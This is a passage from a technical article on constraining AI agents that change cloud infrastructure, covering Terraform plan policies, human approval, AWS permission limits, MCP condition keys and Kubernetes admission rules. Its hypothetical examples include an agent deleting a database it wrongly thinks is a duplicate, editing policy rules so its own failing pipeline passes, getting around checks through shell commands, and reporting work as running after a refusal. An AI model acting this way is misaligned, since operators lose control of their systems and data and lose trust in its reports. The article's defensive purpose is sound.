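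Agents can ignore a registry unless a rule requires them to use it. The plan data records where Terraform obtained each module, so a policy can reject modules from outside the registry. The policy also has to reject buckets that the agent defines without a module. HashiCorp recommends this arrangement and sells the registry, but the reasoning holds for any store of reviewed modules. The modules need ongoing maintenance. An agent that needs an unsupported option has to wait for someone to add it, and a fault in an approved module spreads to every team that uses it.

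### Human approval

HashiCorp's article also argues that AI has moved the bottleneck from writing infrastructure code to verifying and approving it. The company gives no measurements, but if agents produce changes faster, the people who approve them will get more requests. Someone who receives dozens of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, may start approving them without reading them, and the approval step would then delay changes and record who approved them but provide little protection.

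This objection is plausible, though HashiCorp offers no data on how carefully reviewers read, and the studies of generated code below don't measure it either. It also supports requiring approval less often better than it supports removing approval entirely. Approval makes most sense where a mistake would be serious and a rule can't determine whether the change is right, such as deleting or replacing anything that stores data, opening a resource to the public or widening permissions. An agent can create a private bucket from an approved module in a test account without human review.

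A team can use the plan to separate changes that apply automatically from those that need human approval. For example, it can turn on auto-apply and add an overridable rule that fails whenever the plan deletes a database. Most runs then finish automatically, while a database deletion pauses until someone with the right permission overrides the failure, and the agent must not have that permission.

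The plan shows only that Terraform will delete the old database. The reviewer also needs to know which account it is in, when anyone last used it and whether a tested backup exists, so the pipeline or a colleague has to supply this information. Deletions and replacements should come at the top of the request, along with any policy warnings and any security settings that are still unknown. The agent's summary helps explain the change, but it repeats the agent's assumptions. If the agent has mistaken the database for a duplicate, the summary will describe it as one.

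A wrong change can also look like an improvement. In an example from *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to fix a configuration that left a machine's disks unencrypted. The model instead removed the machine's public network address and left the disks unencrypted. Chauhan suggests that a reviewer might accept this repair because it appears to improve security, though the study didn't test it on reviewers.

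### How well models write and repair infrastructure code

*Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) tested models on IaC-Eval, a benchmark of 458 tasks. Each task describes cloud infrastructure in ordinary language, and the model has to write a Terraform program that passes the benchmark's checks. GPT-5 scored 12.5 out of 100 with a few examples in its prompt, and 54.9 when the prompt also included hints from similar solved tasks.

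The paper's own system, MACOG, divides the work among several agents and sends them errors from Terraform, a policy engine and a test deployment to correct. GPT-5 scored 74.0 with MACOG. The score fell to 56.9 without the test deployment and to about 61 without the security checks, which suggests that these checks contribute much of the improvement. These results need caution because the caption of the main results table describes the MACOG column as "placeholder values", although the GPT-5 figure appears again elsewhere in the paper. Newer models may also score higher.

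Chauhan studied repair instead of generation. The study tested three models with three methods on 50 Terraform files and 20 Kubernetes files, each with a known fault, for a total of 630 runs. A repair counted as a success if the file was still readable, the original Checkov warning was gone and no new warning had appeared. Every Terraform repair was readable, but most first attempts failed at least one of the other two conditions. The table gives the percentage of successful Terraform repairs.

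| Model | One attempt, told to fix the file | One attempt, told which rule failed | Up to three attempts, with scanner feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | 34 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 | 32 | 68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50 | 42 | 70 |

Oddly, the models did worse on a single attempt when they knew which rule had failed. Chauhan suggests this happened because the more detailed prompt also required a stricter output format and drew the models' attention to one resource in files where several had the same fault. Feedback after a failed attempt helped much more. With Opus, 17 repairs succeeded on the first attempt, 28 on the second and only one on the third.

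Repairs of public exposure, the bucket mistake in the running example, improved most. Across the three models, the success rate rose from 17% with the plain instruction to 94% with feedback. The benchmark has only six such files, so these rates represent 3 and 17 successful runs out of 18. Kubernetes files were easier, and both Claude models repaired all 20 with every method.

The experiment takes its faulty files from Checkov's test suite and uses Checkov both to give the models feedback and to grade the results. The 92% therefore shows that Opus can usually get a file to pass Checkov's checks when Checkov reports what is still wrong, but not that the repaired file still works as intended. Under the study's definition, deleting the faulty resource could count as a successful repair.

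The same limit applies to scanners in everyday use. A pass means that the files broke none of the scanner's rules. Checkov can flag the public bucket, but not the six surplus GPU machines.

Models can also write the rules. In *ARPACCINO*, Romeo, Arena and colleagues (2025) had three models turn five plain-language policies into Rego for a single Terraform set-up. Working alone, Qwen3 and GPT-4o wrote no valid rules, and documentation didn't help. With tools that checked the rules and returned the errors, Qwen3 got four right and GPT-4o got all five. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five correct rules under every condition. Three of the policies also required a change to the infrastructure code, and GPT-4o managed only one of these changes.

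Five prompts are too few to give a reliable error rate. The full system also relied on an outside expert, who reviewed the meaning of each rule and could reject it. The paper describes automating this review as future work.

The paper includes one of the generated rules, which is meant to allow only virtual machines with four processor cores. The rule works on the paper's example, but it checks only the top level of the plan's final values. Terraform lists resources from modules at a lower level, so a machine with eight cores inside a module would pass. In an organisation that requires approved modules, the rule would miss almost every machine. It would also pass a machine whose core count is unknown until Terraform applies the plan.

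### Where plan checks fail on their own

Plan checks miss direct API calls, and they can produce wrong results when they do run, because a plan's accuracy depends on the accuracy of its state file.

If the state file is missing, Terraform treats the infrastructure as if it didn't exist and plans to create all of it again. Because the plan contains only creations, it passes a rule against deletions. The danger often comes afterwards, when someone has to remove the duplicates without removing the originals. The deletion of DataTalks.Club's database, which a later section covers, began with a missing state file. A state file from the wrong environment can do damage sooner. If a run combines the test environment's code with production's state file, Terraform plans to delete the production resources that aren't in the code. A rule against deletions would stop this only if it is set to block the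 run.

Planning can also run code. To produce a plan, Terraform starts its plug-ins and normally looks up information that the configuration requests. Some plug-ins can run other programs to get that information. Code that the agent wrote or downloaded may therefore run inside the pipeline, where it might be able to reach the pipeline's cloud credential, before any policy has evaluated the plan. Rejecting the plan afterwards doesn't undo what the code did. Speculative plans, which teams use to preview changes they don't yet intend to apply, carry the same risk.

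Within an HCP Terraform run, only pre-plan tasks can reject unapproved plug-ins and modules before planning starts. It also helps to run planning in an isolated environment with a short-lived, read-only credential.

The agent may also be able to edit the checks. When a team keeps its policies in a connected repository, HCP Terraform automatically uses the new version after each push, so an agent with write access to that repository can change the rules for its own next run. It may do this without bad intentions if it has to get a failing pipeline to pass and the rule is easier to change than the code.

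The rules should be in a separate repository that the agent can read but not write to, with a person reviewing every change. The files that define the pipeline and any list of scanner exceptions need the same protection. Independent review matters in systems like ARPaCCino, where the same model writes the rule and corrects the infrastructure to satisfy it, because a misinterpretation of the policy can make both wrong in the same way. In ARPaCCino, the outside expert is the only independent check on the rule's meaning.

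### Drift detection

Drift detection looks for changes that bypassed the pipeline. HCP Terraform's health assessments can compare a project's real resources with its code. They can also check whether conditions the team wrote into the code still hold, which HashiCorp calls continuous validation.

HashiCorp's *Health* describes these assessments as periodic, so a change can go undetected until the next one. An older edition of the manual gives an interval of about 4 hours, and another edition gives about 24 hours. With a daily check, a bucket that an agent made public by a direct call could stay public for up to a day before anyone got an alert, or about 12 hours on average if such changes happen at random times. Responding to the alert takes more time.

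Once Terraform has found drift, applying the code again usually restores the settings described in the code. This makes the bucket private, but it doesn't bring back the records in a deleted database. If the drift is an emergency fix that an engineer made by hand, applying the code removes the fix. Somebody has to decide whether the code or the real infrastructure is right, so letting an agent correct all drift automatically is risky.

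Some faults are hard to find by comparing settings. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Terraform reports success even though a fault at the cloud provider has left a machine without its firewall rules. An agent can investigate such problems with logs, measurements and test connections, but its diagnostic tools may be faulty too. RIVA therefore checks a property with two different tools before reaching a conclusion.

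The paper tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents detect, locate and explain faults in running cloud applications. With working tools, an ordinary agent completed 28.0% of the tasks and RIVA completed 43.8%. When one of the tools returned empty results, the figures were 27.3% and 50.0%. RIVA's better result with a broken tool is strange and suggests that the differences partly reflect chance. When the researchers required three different tools, RIVA completed no tasks because the benchmark didn't offer enough ways to check the same thing.

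The benchmark covers faults in general, not just Terraform drift, and the study measured accuracy but not how soon an agent would notice a change. Even so, RIVA failed at least half the tasks overall, with or without the broken tool. For settings that Terraform manages, its ordinary comparison of code and resources is the better first check, and an agent like RIVA is more useful for investigating faults that this comparison can't find.

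## Permission limits set by the cloud account and organisation

The cloud provider checks the credential's permissions before it carries out an API call, so it can refuse a direct call that drift detection would find only after the call had changed something. The check is the same whether the call comes from a tool behind a gateway, a Terraform apply or a command that the agent runs itself.

On AWS, several groups of people can limit the same agent. A team chooses what its agent's role may do, security staff can cap that role's permissions, and central administrators can restrict whole accounts. In *Agents at the center*, Albertson (2026) quotes Neha Rungta of AWS as saying that an agent "should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions".

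### How AWS decides a request

An AWS policy is a short document whose statements allow or deny actions on particular resources, sometimes only under certain conditions. AWS refuses any request that no statement allows. When the caller and the resource are in the same account, up to four kinds of policy normally decide the outcome:

- An identity policy belongs to a role and grants it permissions. The policies below only restrict what it grants.
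- A permission boundary sets the most that one role can do, however generous its identity policy is.
- A session policy restricts one set of temporary credentials. A program supplies it when it requests the credentials.
- A service control policy (SCP) is a rule, set above individual accounts, that limits the permissions anyone in them can have. A company can manage its AWS accounts together as an "organization", and its SCPs apply to the accounts inside.

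AWS describes the effective permissions as an intersection, so a request has to be inside every limit at once:

allowed = (identity policy ∩ permission boundary ∩ session policy ∩ SCPs) − explicit denials

If a role has no permissions boundary, or its credentials have no session policy, that limit does not apply. A service control policy (SCP) can apply to the whole organisation, a group of accounts (an organisational unit) or a single account, and the SCPs at every level must allow a request. AWS supplies a default SCP that allows everything, so many organisations only add denials.

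The table shows how four requests from an agent might turn out.

| Request | Identity policy | Permission boundary | Session policy | SCPs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a bucket | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allow | Allowed |
| Create a new role | Allows | No statement | Allows | Allow | Refused |
| Delete a bucket | Allows | Allows | No statement | Allow | Refused |
| Delete a database | Allows | Allows | Allows | Deny | Refused |

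A missing permission normally has the same effect as a denial, but this can change when a resource, such as a storage bucket or encryption key, has its own policy. Within one account, a bucket's policy can grant a role access that the role's identity policy leaves out. A permission missing from the role's permissions boundary or session policy still blocks the request if the bucket's policy names the role, but not if the bucket's policy names a specific session of that role. Explicit denials and service control policies (SCPs) apply in both cases.

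When the caller and the resource are in different accounts, both accounts have to allow the request. Some resources have stricter rules even within one account. For example, only callers listed in a role's trust policy can use that role.

An administrator who wants to be sure that an agent never deletes a bucket should explicitly deny the action, because if the agent's identity policy only omits the permission, someone can still grant it in the bucket's policy.

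### Blocking the database deletion

In the running example, the agent takes an old database for a duplicate and tries to delete it. Its role allows the deletion. Suppose the central administrators have attached this SCP to the test account:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "DenyDatabaseDeletion",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": ["rds:DeleteDBInstance", "rds:DeleteDBCluster"],
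    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

The prefix `rds` stands for AWS's relational database service. When the agent runs the deletion command, AWS finds an explicit denial and returns an error. The same happens if the agent goes through AWS's managed server, which uses the developer's credentials.

If the agent removes the database from the Terraform files and a colleague approves the plan, the apply still fails at the deletion, because the service control policy (SCP) also covers the pipeline's role, which is in the same account. By then Terraform may already have made other changes from the plan, and it doesn't reverse them. It is better to catch the deletion in the plan and keep the SCP for cases that the plan check misses.

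This policy also stops people from deleting databases that nobody needs. Administrators can add a condition that exempts one role, which staff use for approved deletions. The agent must not be able to use that role, change it or create another role that matches the exemption.

An agent with permission to edit roles could widen its own identity policy, but it can't change a service control policy (SCP) from an ordinary account. Only the organisation's management account, or an account the organisation has assigned this job, can do that. An SCP's denial therefore holds even if the agent has full administrator rights in the test account.

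A mistake in an SCP also affects everyone the policy covers, so it can stop pipelines and emergency repairs as well as agents. It makes sense to attach a new SCP to one less important account first.

### Separate accounts for test and production

An identity policy can't by itself give a role access to another account's resources. If test and production are in separate accounts, an agent with a credential for the test account can't delete a production database unless someone has granted it that access in the production account.

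Using separate accounts for test and production also helps when a test run uses production's state file by mistake. If the run's credential works only in the test account, the apply can't delete the production resources that the plan marks for deletion.

Separate accounts also let administrators set different limits. They can put all production accounts in one organisational unit and attach strict SCPs to it, while the test accounts get looser ones. An agent might create and delete freely in a test account but only read in production, where a pipeline makes the changes.

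The old database is in the test account, but its records exist nowhere else. If administrators allow deletions in that account because they assume test data is disposable, account separation leaves the database less protected than it would be in production. To protect it, they have to move it or apply the deletion SCP to both accounts.

A production role that trusts the agent's role in the test account also reconnects the two accounts. Administrators have to check production roles' trust policies for this, because the agent's own identity policy doesn't show which roles trust it.

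### A separate role for the agent

AWS chief executive Matt Garman has written that an agent working for an employee should inherit at most that employee's permissions, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). He expects many jobs to need fewer permissions than that.

How an organisation can enforce a narrower role depends on who controls the agent's code. With a ready-made coding assistant, the developer names a role in a configuration file, and the organisation can't change how the assistant requests credentials. AWS recommends creating roles specifically for agents and telling developers to use them, but acknowledges that this depends on the developers' cooperation.

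A permission boundary on the agent's role limits the damage if someone later grants that role too many permissions. It has no effect if the developer configures the agent to use their own administrator role instead. Putting a boundary on the administrator role would cover that case, but it would also restrict the developer's own work. A service control policy (SCP) that blocks actions only agents should avoid would also restrict the developer, unless it can distinguish the agent's requests.

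Boundaries also help prevent agents from widening their permissions. If an agent needs to create roles for the programs it deploys, its policy can require every new role to have an approved boundary. Without that condition, the agent could create a role more powerful than its own.

AWS suggests tagging agents' roles, for example with the key `Usage` and the value `Agent`, so that administrators can list them and find any that lack a boundary. It also recommends quarterly reviews, because developers tend to add permissions as an agent gains tools and rarely remove the old ones.

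An agent that serves many users through a single broad role could show one user another user's data. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes an AWS example in which sales and finance staff share an agent. Each request includes the user's department in a signed token, and the database returns only that department's records. The document-search service filters results at the application level, and AWS recommends separate document collections with IAM policies where stricter isolation is necessary. The document filter is therefore a weaker safeguard than the database restriction, although AWS presents the overall design as secure against manipulated prompts.

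### Credentials for a single run

A long-lived key works until someone revokes it, even if it has leaked into a log or a repository, whereas temporary credentials expire by themselves. On AWS, a program gets temporary credentials by calling `AssumeRole` with a role, a duration and, optionally, a session policy.

For the GPU environment, the program that starts the agent could request one-hour credentials. Their session policy would allow the agent to create buckets whose names begin with `gpu-batch` and to start machines in one region. The policy would include no database permissions, so the agent couldn't delete a database during this run, even though its role allows deletion for other tasks.

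AWS recommends narrowing permissions further by having the agent's code request new credentials for each tool call. A tool that only looks things up then gets read-only credentials, even if another tool in the same program can write. The hosting platform, Bedrock AgentCore, has no setting that narrows an agent's main role for individual calls, so developers have to put these requests in the code.

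Session policies limit an agent only if the agent can't reach the main role's broader credential. An agent with a command shell in an environment that holds that credential may be able to use it directly, without the session policies applying. The main role should therefore have few permissions of its own. It is safer still for a separate program outside the agent's environment to request the credentials and choose the session policy.

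Giving a credential a short lifetime mainly limits what someone can do with it after the run. It does little about mistakes during the run, since deleting a database takes one call. A token's permissions matter more than its age. One of the accidents covered in a later section involved an over-broad token for the hosting company Railway.

### What AWS IAM for Agents offers

Several agents often share a role. If one of them deletes a database, AWS's activity log records the role but may not show which agent did it, and a policy written for the role applies equally to all of them. AWS IAM for Agents, announced on 1 December 2026, is meant to separate the agents. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that every agent and sub-agent will get a verifiable identity with its own credentials, but doesn't give a release date.

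KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) describes the identities as previewed and reports no prices or date for general availability. It says AWS hadn't yet explained how the identities would work with existing roles. The article relies on Amazon's briefing and ITPro's coverage, so it adds little independent confirmation.

Two other reports describe an AWS preview that closely resembles this product, although neither uses the product's name. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that AWS assigns an agent an identity using information from the service that runs it. Customers can use the identity in access policies and see it in the activity log, even when several agents share a role. The preview supports agents in AWS's Kubernetes service (EKS) and in AgentCore.

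According to *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), the preview is free and available in AWS's commercial regions. AWS compares the running program with an identity template before it issues a credential. Signed tokens last up to an hour, and certificates last 12 hours by default. Administrators can shorten the certificate lifetime to one hour, which seems sensible for an agent that finishes in minutes.

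If these reports describe IAM for Agents, customers could try it in early December 2026, but AWS hadn't made it generally available. Part of the idea is older. AWS's *Understanding agent identities* explains that AgentCore automatically creates an identity for each agent deployed on it, and that customers can use this identity in IAM policies.

Giving an agent a separate identity doesn't reduce its permissions. As KBY Technologies points out, an agent under a broad role can still do everything that role allows. To restrict the agent, somebody has to write a policy that treats the new identity differently.

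On 29 November, AWS also released a preview of IAM Credential Broker, a related service that supplies credentials for systems outside AWS, including Snowflake, Salesforce, Azure and Google Cloud. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* reports that an agent acting for a user gets only that user's permissions, and that programs using the OAuth login standard receive short-lived tokens. After the user approves access once, the service renews the tokens in the background, so the agent's access can last much longer than any one token.

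Agents on developers' laptops are harder to identify because they usually run under the developer's own login. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, notes that coding agents leave recognisable markers when they start other programs. For example, Claude Code sets a variable with its session number. A company's login system could add this information to the token it issues, and AWS's trusted identity propagation feature could then carry it into the activity log.

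Steele's method makes it easier to investigate a missing bucket. It assumes that agents don't hide, which he considers generally true. That assumption is reasonable for a log, but it is a weak basis for a rule that lets people but not agents delete things. The evidence comes from the laptop, where the agent can run programs.

### Condition keys for AWS's managed MCP servers

AWS offers a more reliable marker for requests that pass through its own managed MCP servers. These servers label each call with two condition keys, which are facts about a request that a policy can test. The first, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, is true for any request that came through a managed server. The second, `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, contains that server's name, such as `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`.

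A statement in a policy or an SCP can use the first key to block deletions:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["s3:DeleteObject", "s3:DeleteBucket"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"Bool": {"aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true"}}
}
```

To shut off the managed servers completely, AWS suggests an SCP that denies all actions under the same condition. Neither version covers commands that the agent runs in a shell.

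A missing key can also make a rule stricter than intended. One of AWS's examples is meant to allow Kubernetes operations through the EKS MCP server but not through AWS's general one. It denies them whenever `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` isn't equal to the EKS server's name. A direct command doesn't have this key, and AWS treats a "not equal" condition as true when the key is absent, so the rule would also block a developer or pipeline that works without an MCP server. A version in AWS's longer security post avoids this by denying the operations only when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is also true.

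A company can also run an MCP server itself, using AWS's published code or its own. AWS doesn't add the keys to requests from that server, because those requests arrive like requests from any other program with a credential. With a managed server, AWS controls the component that forwards the request, so it can add the keys where the caller can't forge them.

The company can make a self-managed server attach custom labels, called session tags, when it requests credentials. For example, the server might set `AccessType` to `AI`, and a policy can then deny deletions to any session with that tag. This requires changes to the server's code and works only while nobody tampers with that code. Every copy of the server has to add the same tag, because the deny rule won't match a session without it.

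### Old denials that no longer work

AWS used to have separate permissions for using its MCP server. Administrators could deny `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp` to block the server, or `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool` to block its tools for making changes. AWS now warns in its troubleshooting guide that these actions and `aws-mcp:CallReadOnlyTool` "no longer have any effect". The server passes each request to the underlying service, and only the permissions for that service apply.

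An old denial is dangerous because it remains in the policy and looks correct to a reviewer, but doesn't stop the agent from using the server. Nothing fails when the agent does so, which means a team may never have a reason to open a troubleshooting guide. An old allow statement does no harm, because nobody needs that permission any more.

Administrators should search all their policies and SCPs for `aws-mcp:` and replace any denials they find. AWS's replacement denies every action where `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true, which suits a team that wanted to block the server entirely. A team that had blocked only the tools for making changes would also lose read access, so it should list the actions to deny instead. A harmless test request through the server can then confirm that the new rule works.

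### Resource control policies, Google Cloud and Azure

Service control policies (SCPs) limit only the identities in an organisation's own accounts. If an agent makes a bucket public, the organisation's SCPs don't stop an outsider from reading it. A resource control policy (RCP) instead limits access to the resources, whoever makes the request. An RCP can deny anyone outside the organisation access to stored objects, so the bucket's contents stay private despite the agent's mistake.

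Resource control policies (RCPs) work only with services on AWS's supported list, which started with five in 2024, including S3 storage, and has since grown. Administrators should check that the list covers their databases before relying on an RCP to protect them. AWS also advises checking whether a service supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP) condition keys in RCPs.

Google Cloud's Organization Policy instead restricts how people may configure resources. Administrators set constraints for the organisation, a folder or a single project (roughly Google's counterpart to an AWS account). One built-in constraint prevents public access to storage. Administrators can also write their own constraints, which test fields in a request to create or update a resource. These constraints generally don't block deletions. Administrators can block deletions with IAM deny policies, which withhold chosen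 permissions from chosen users, much like a denial in an SCP.

Azure Policy examines a resource's properties. It can deny a request that breaks a rule, change the request or merely record the violation, and its `denyAction` effect can block deletions of chosen resource types. A separate system, Azure role-based access control, handles who may make a request, so Azure Policy doesn't normally consider that. Azure Policy also scans existing resources regularly, so it can find badly configured ones that were created before the rule.

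| Control | What it can inspect | Database deletion | Public bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS SCP | Caller, action, resource and condition keys | Can deny it | Can deny some of the changes that cause it |
| AWS RCP | The same kinds of facts, including for outside callers | Can deny it if the service supports RCPs | Can refuse outsiders who try to read it |
| Google Organization Policy | Configuration in requests to create or update | Generally needs an IAM deny policy instead | Can prohibit it |
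| Azure Policy | Resource properties and, for some rules, deletion requests | Can deny it | Can prohibit it |

Administrators can't translate a set of AWS SCPs line by line for another cloud. On Google Cloud, an organisation needs Organization Policy for configuration and deny policies for deletion. On Azure, it needs role-based access control to separate the agent from other callers. On AWS, it often needs a plan check or a service setting for details that Azure Policy or Google's constraints could test directly.

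### Accounts and roles outside the limits

Service control policies (SCPs) don't apply to an organisation's management account, which is a good reason to keep agents and ordinary workloads out of it. They also don't restrict service-linked roles, which AWS services use to do their own work. If an agent calls an AWS service that then uses such a role, SCPs apply to the agent's request but not to the calls the service makes with that role. SCPs still apply to ordinary roles that a customer creates for a service.

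An account that leaves an organisation loses that organisation's SCPs. Wiz's *Top AWS re:Invent Announcements for Security Teams in 2025* notes that moving an account between organisations used to leave it briefly outside both, without SCPs or the organisation's activity log. AWS now allows direct transfers, but the new organisation's SCPs may differ, so administrators should compare them before a move.

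Agents that also work in other clouds or in business software need separate limits there. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that the industry hasn't fully worked out how to govern all these agents together. She also recommends independent tests when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent platform and the security controls.

### Requests that pass every permission check

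A policy can test a setting only if the provider exposes it as a condition key. AWS exposes the machine type, so an SCP can ban the most expensive GPU models. It doesn't expose the number of machines in a request, so a rule that allows the agent to start two also allows it to start eight. AWS also doesn't keep a running total of resources or money for these policies. A separate budget system tracks spending, and a budget action can attach an SCP after spending passes a threshold.

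A service control policy (SCP) can allow or deny changes to a bucket's access policy, but it can't base that decision on whether the new policy would make the bucket public. AWS has a separate setting, S3 Block Public Access, that overrides policies that grant public access. It is on by default for new buckets, but an agent with enough permission can turn it off. Administrators can turn it on for the whole account and use an SCP to stop anyone from changing it.

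Account and organisation permission limits can't block harmful actions that don't go through the cloud API. A service control policy (SCP) that denies deletion stops the agent from removing the database, but an agent that can log in to the database may still delete every record inside it. The database's own permissions and backups have to protect against that. Limits on which networks may send cloud requests also don't stop an agent that works from an approved network.

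Other harmful actions use permissions that the agent needs. An agent that is allowed to write results to a bucket can overwrite the wrong file, and nothing in the request to AWS shows that the old file was valuable. The job in the running example can read its bucket legitimately and then send the data to an unlisted host. An SCP also doesn't check the manifest that gives the job host privileges.

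## Admission control in Kubernetes clusters

The manifest for the container with host privileges goes to the cluster's own API server, where admission control is the first check that examines the manifest's contents.

### One request through the API server

Suppose the agent submits its batch work as a Job, a Kubernetes object that starts pods and tracks them until they finish. It puts the Job in `gpu-batch`, a namespace, which is a named section of a cluster with its own permissions and limits. After authentication and authorisation, the request goes through four steps:

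1. Mutating checks can change the object, for example by filling in a missing CPU request.
2. The API server validates the object's format.
3. Validating checks can refuse the object but can't change it.
4. The API server writes the object to etcd, the cluster's database.

The general access guide places step 2 after all admission checks. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* more precisely places it between the mutating and validating checks. This order helps security because the validating checks examine the object in its final form, including anything a mutating check added.

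A cluster can have several authorisation modules, and Kubernetes passes a request on to admission control if any one of them approves it. Kubernetes then rejects the request if any admission controller refuses it.

Once the API server has stored the Job, the Job controller, a program in the control plane, sends the API server a request to create each pod. Each request goes through the same checks, so a rule about pods takes effect only at this stage. By then the agent has already received a success message for the Job, and the refusal appears later in the Job's event log. An agent that doesn't check the log may report that the work is running. The pod request also carries the controller's identity, so a rule that applies only to the agent's username wouldn't apply to it.

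Admission control covers requests to create, change or delete objects, and some requests to connect to them. It can't block reads, according to the Kubernetes documentation. If the agent is allowed to read the passwords stored in a namespace, only changing its permissions will stop it.

### A rule against host privileges

Kubernetes has a built-in type of rule called a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which has been stable since version 1.30. Its conditions use the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for expressions that are true or false. This policy refuses the running example's container:

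```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: no-host-privileges
spec:
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - resources: ["pods", "pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
  failurePolicy: Fail
  variables:
  - name: containers
    expression: >-
      object.spec.containers
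      + object.spec.?initContainers.orValue([])
      + object.spec.?ephemeralContainers.orValue([])
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      variables.containers.all(c,
        !c.?securityContext.?privileged.orValue(false))
    message: "Privileged containers are not allowed here"
  - expression: >-
      !(object.spec.?hostNetwork.orValue(false)
        || object.spec.?hostPID.orValue(false)
        || object.spec.?hostIPC.orValue(false))
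    message: "Pods may not share the node's network, processes or IPC"
```

The `variables` block collects a pod's ordinary containers, its init containers (which run first to prepare the pod), and any debugging containers added later. Debugging containers are added through a separate part of the API, so `resources` has two entries. The first condition requires that no container is privileged. The agent's container has `privileged: true`, so the condition is false and the API server refuses the pod.

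The question marks handle missing fields. Most manifests omit `privileged`, and `orValue(false)` treats a missing value as false, as Kubernetes does when it runs the container. *KEP-5793*, a Kubernetes design proposal, includes a shorter rule that reads the field directly. That rule would raise an error for a container without security settings, and because its failure policy is `Fail`, the API server would reject a harmless pod.

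The policy has no effect until an administrator binds it to part of the cluster:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: no-host-privileges
spec:
  policyName: no-host-privileges
  validationActions: ["Deny"]
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchExpressions:
      - {key: kubernetes.io/metadata.name, operator: NotIn, values: [kube-system]}
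```

The binding leaves out `kube-system`, where the cluster's own software runs, because some of that software needs access to the machine. The agent should not have permission to create pods there. Changing `Deny` to `Warn` or `Audit` makes the rule report violations without blocking them.

This rule doesn't cover every way to weaken a container's isolation. For example, a pod can mount a folder from the machine's disk. The built-in PodSecurity admission plug-in checks for this and other risks. It is active by default but restricts nothing until an administrator labels a namespace or configures a cluster-wide setting. The label `pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: baseline` applies the Baseline standard to a namespace. For host privileges, the label is the better starting point, and CEL rules are more useful for requirements that the standards don't include.

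### Built-in policies and webhooks

The main alternative to a built-in policy is a webhook, where the API server sends the request to another program over HTTP and waits for its decision. Gatekeeper and Kyverno are widely used open-source programs for this. Gatekeeper evaluates rules with Open Policy Agent, so a team can write them in Rego, while Kyverno policies are Kubernetes manifests.

| | Built-in CEL policy | Webhook |
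|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Inside the API server | In a separate program, often in the same cluster |
| Delay | Evaluation only | Evaluation and a network call |
| Data | The request, the old and new object, the namespace and chosen parameters | The request and anything the program can look up |
| Extra failures | Few, since it needs no other service | The program may be slow, overloaded or unreachable |

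Kubernetes' *KEP-3488*, the proposal for CEL policies, presents them as a way to enforce custom rules with less infrastructure. They should also be faster, though neither proposal gives measurements that compare the two. Last Week in Kubernetes Development (2026) describes a change in May, meant to speed up CEL policies, that stops the API server from converting the same object repeatedly while evaluating them.

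The API server calls mutating webhooks one after another and validating webhooks in parallel. Three webhooks that take 20 milliseconds each would therefore delay a request by about 60 milliseconds in the mutating phase but only about 20 in the validating phase.

Webhooks are necessary when a decision depends on information outside the cluster. Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers* gives the example of checking that a container image is signed with a trusted company key. The check has to fetch the signature, which CEL can't do. Gatekeeper can also keep copies of chosen cluster objects, so a rule can compare a new object with existing ones.

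A CEL policy has limited access to other data through parameters stored in another cluster object. An example in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* compares a deployment's number of copies with a `maxReplicas` value stored separately. Administrators can then use one rule with different limits for test and production. Anyone who can edit the stored value can change the limit, so it needs the same protection as the rule.

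A webhook can also stop responding. SUSE's *Policy evaluation timeout protection* explains that the API server waits only for a set time and then treats the call as a failure. If the `failurePolicy` setting is `Fail`, the server then refuses the request, and if it is `Ignore`, the request continues without that check.

`Fail` is the safer choice for host privileges, but it can cause an outage. If the webhook runs in the cluster and its pods crash, the API server may refuse the replacement pods because it can't reach the webhook. Operators usually avoid this by running several copies and exempting the webhook's own namespace. The exempt namespace has weaker checks, so agents shouldn't be able to create anything in it.

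Kubernetes recommends `Ignore` during the first rollout of a webhook, when a faulty configuration could block ordinary work. A team can easily forget to change it later, because the webhook works normally until its first outage. The API server counts the requests it lets through after a webhook failure in `apiserver_admission_webhook_fail_open_count`. An alert on any increase in this metric would reveal the problem, but only after the request that triggered it had been let through.

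It makes sense to put simple prohibitions, such as the ban on host privileges, in built-in policies and to use webhooks for checks that need outside data. An outage of Kyverno or Gatekeeper then affects image signature checks but not the ban on privileged containers.

### ResourceQuota and LimitRange

The policy above judges each pod separately, so it would allow a thousand ordinary pods as readily as one. A ResourceQuota limits the total that a namespace may hold. For each resource, the API server admits a pod only if

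used + requested ≤ quota

A LimitRange sets limits for individual containers or pods, and can supply default values. If a quota covers CPUs, the API server rejects a pod that doesn't specify how many it needs, unless a LimitRange supplies a default.

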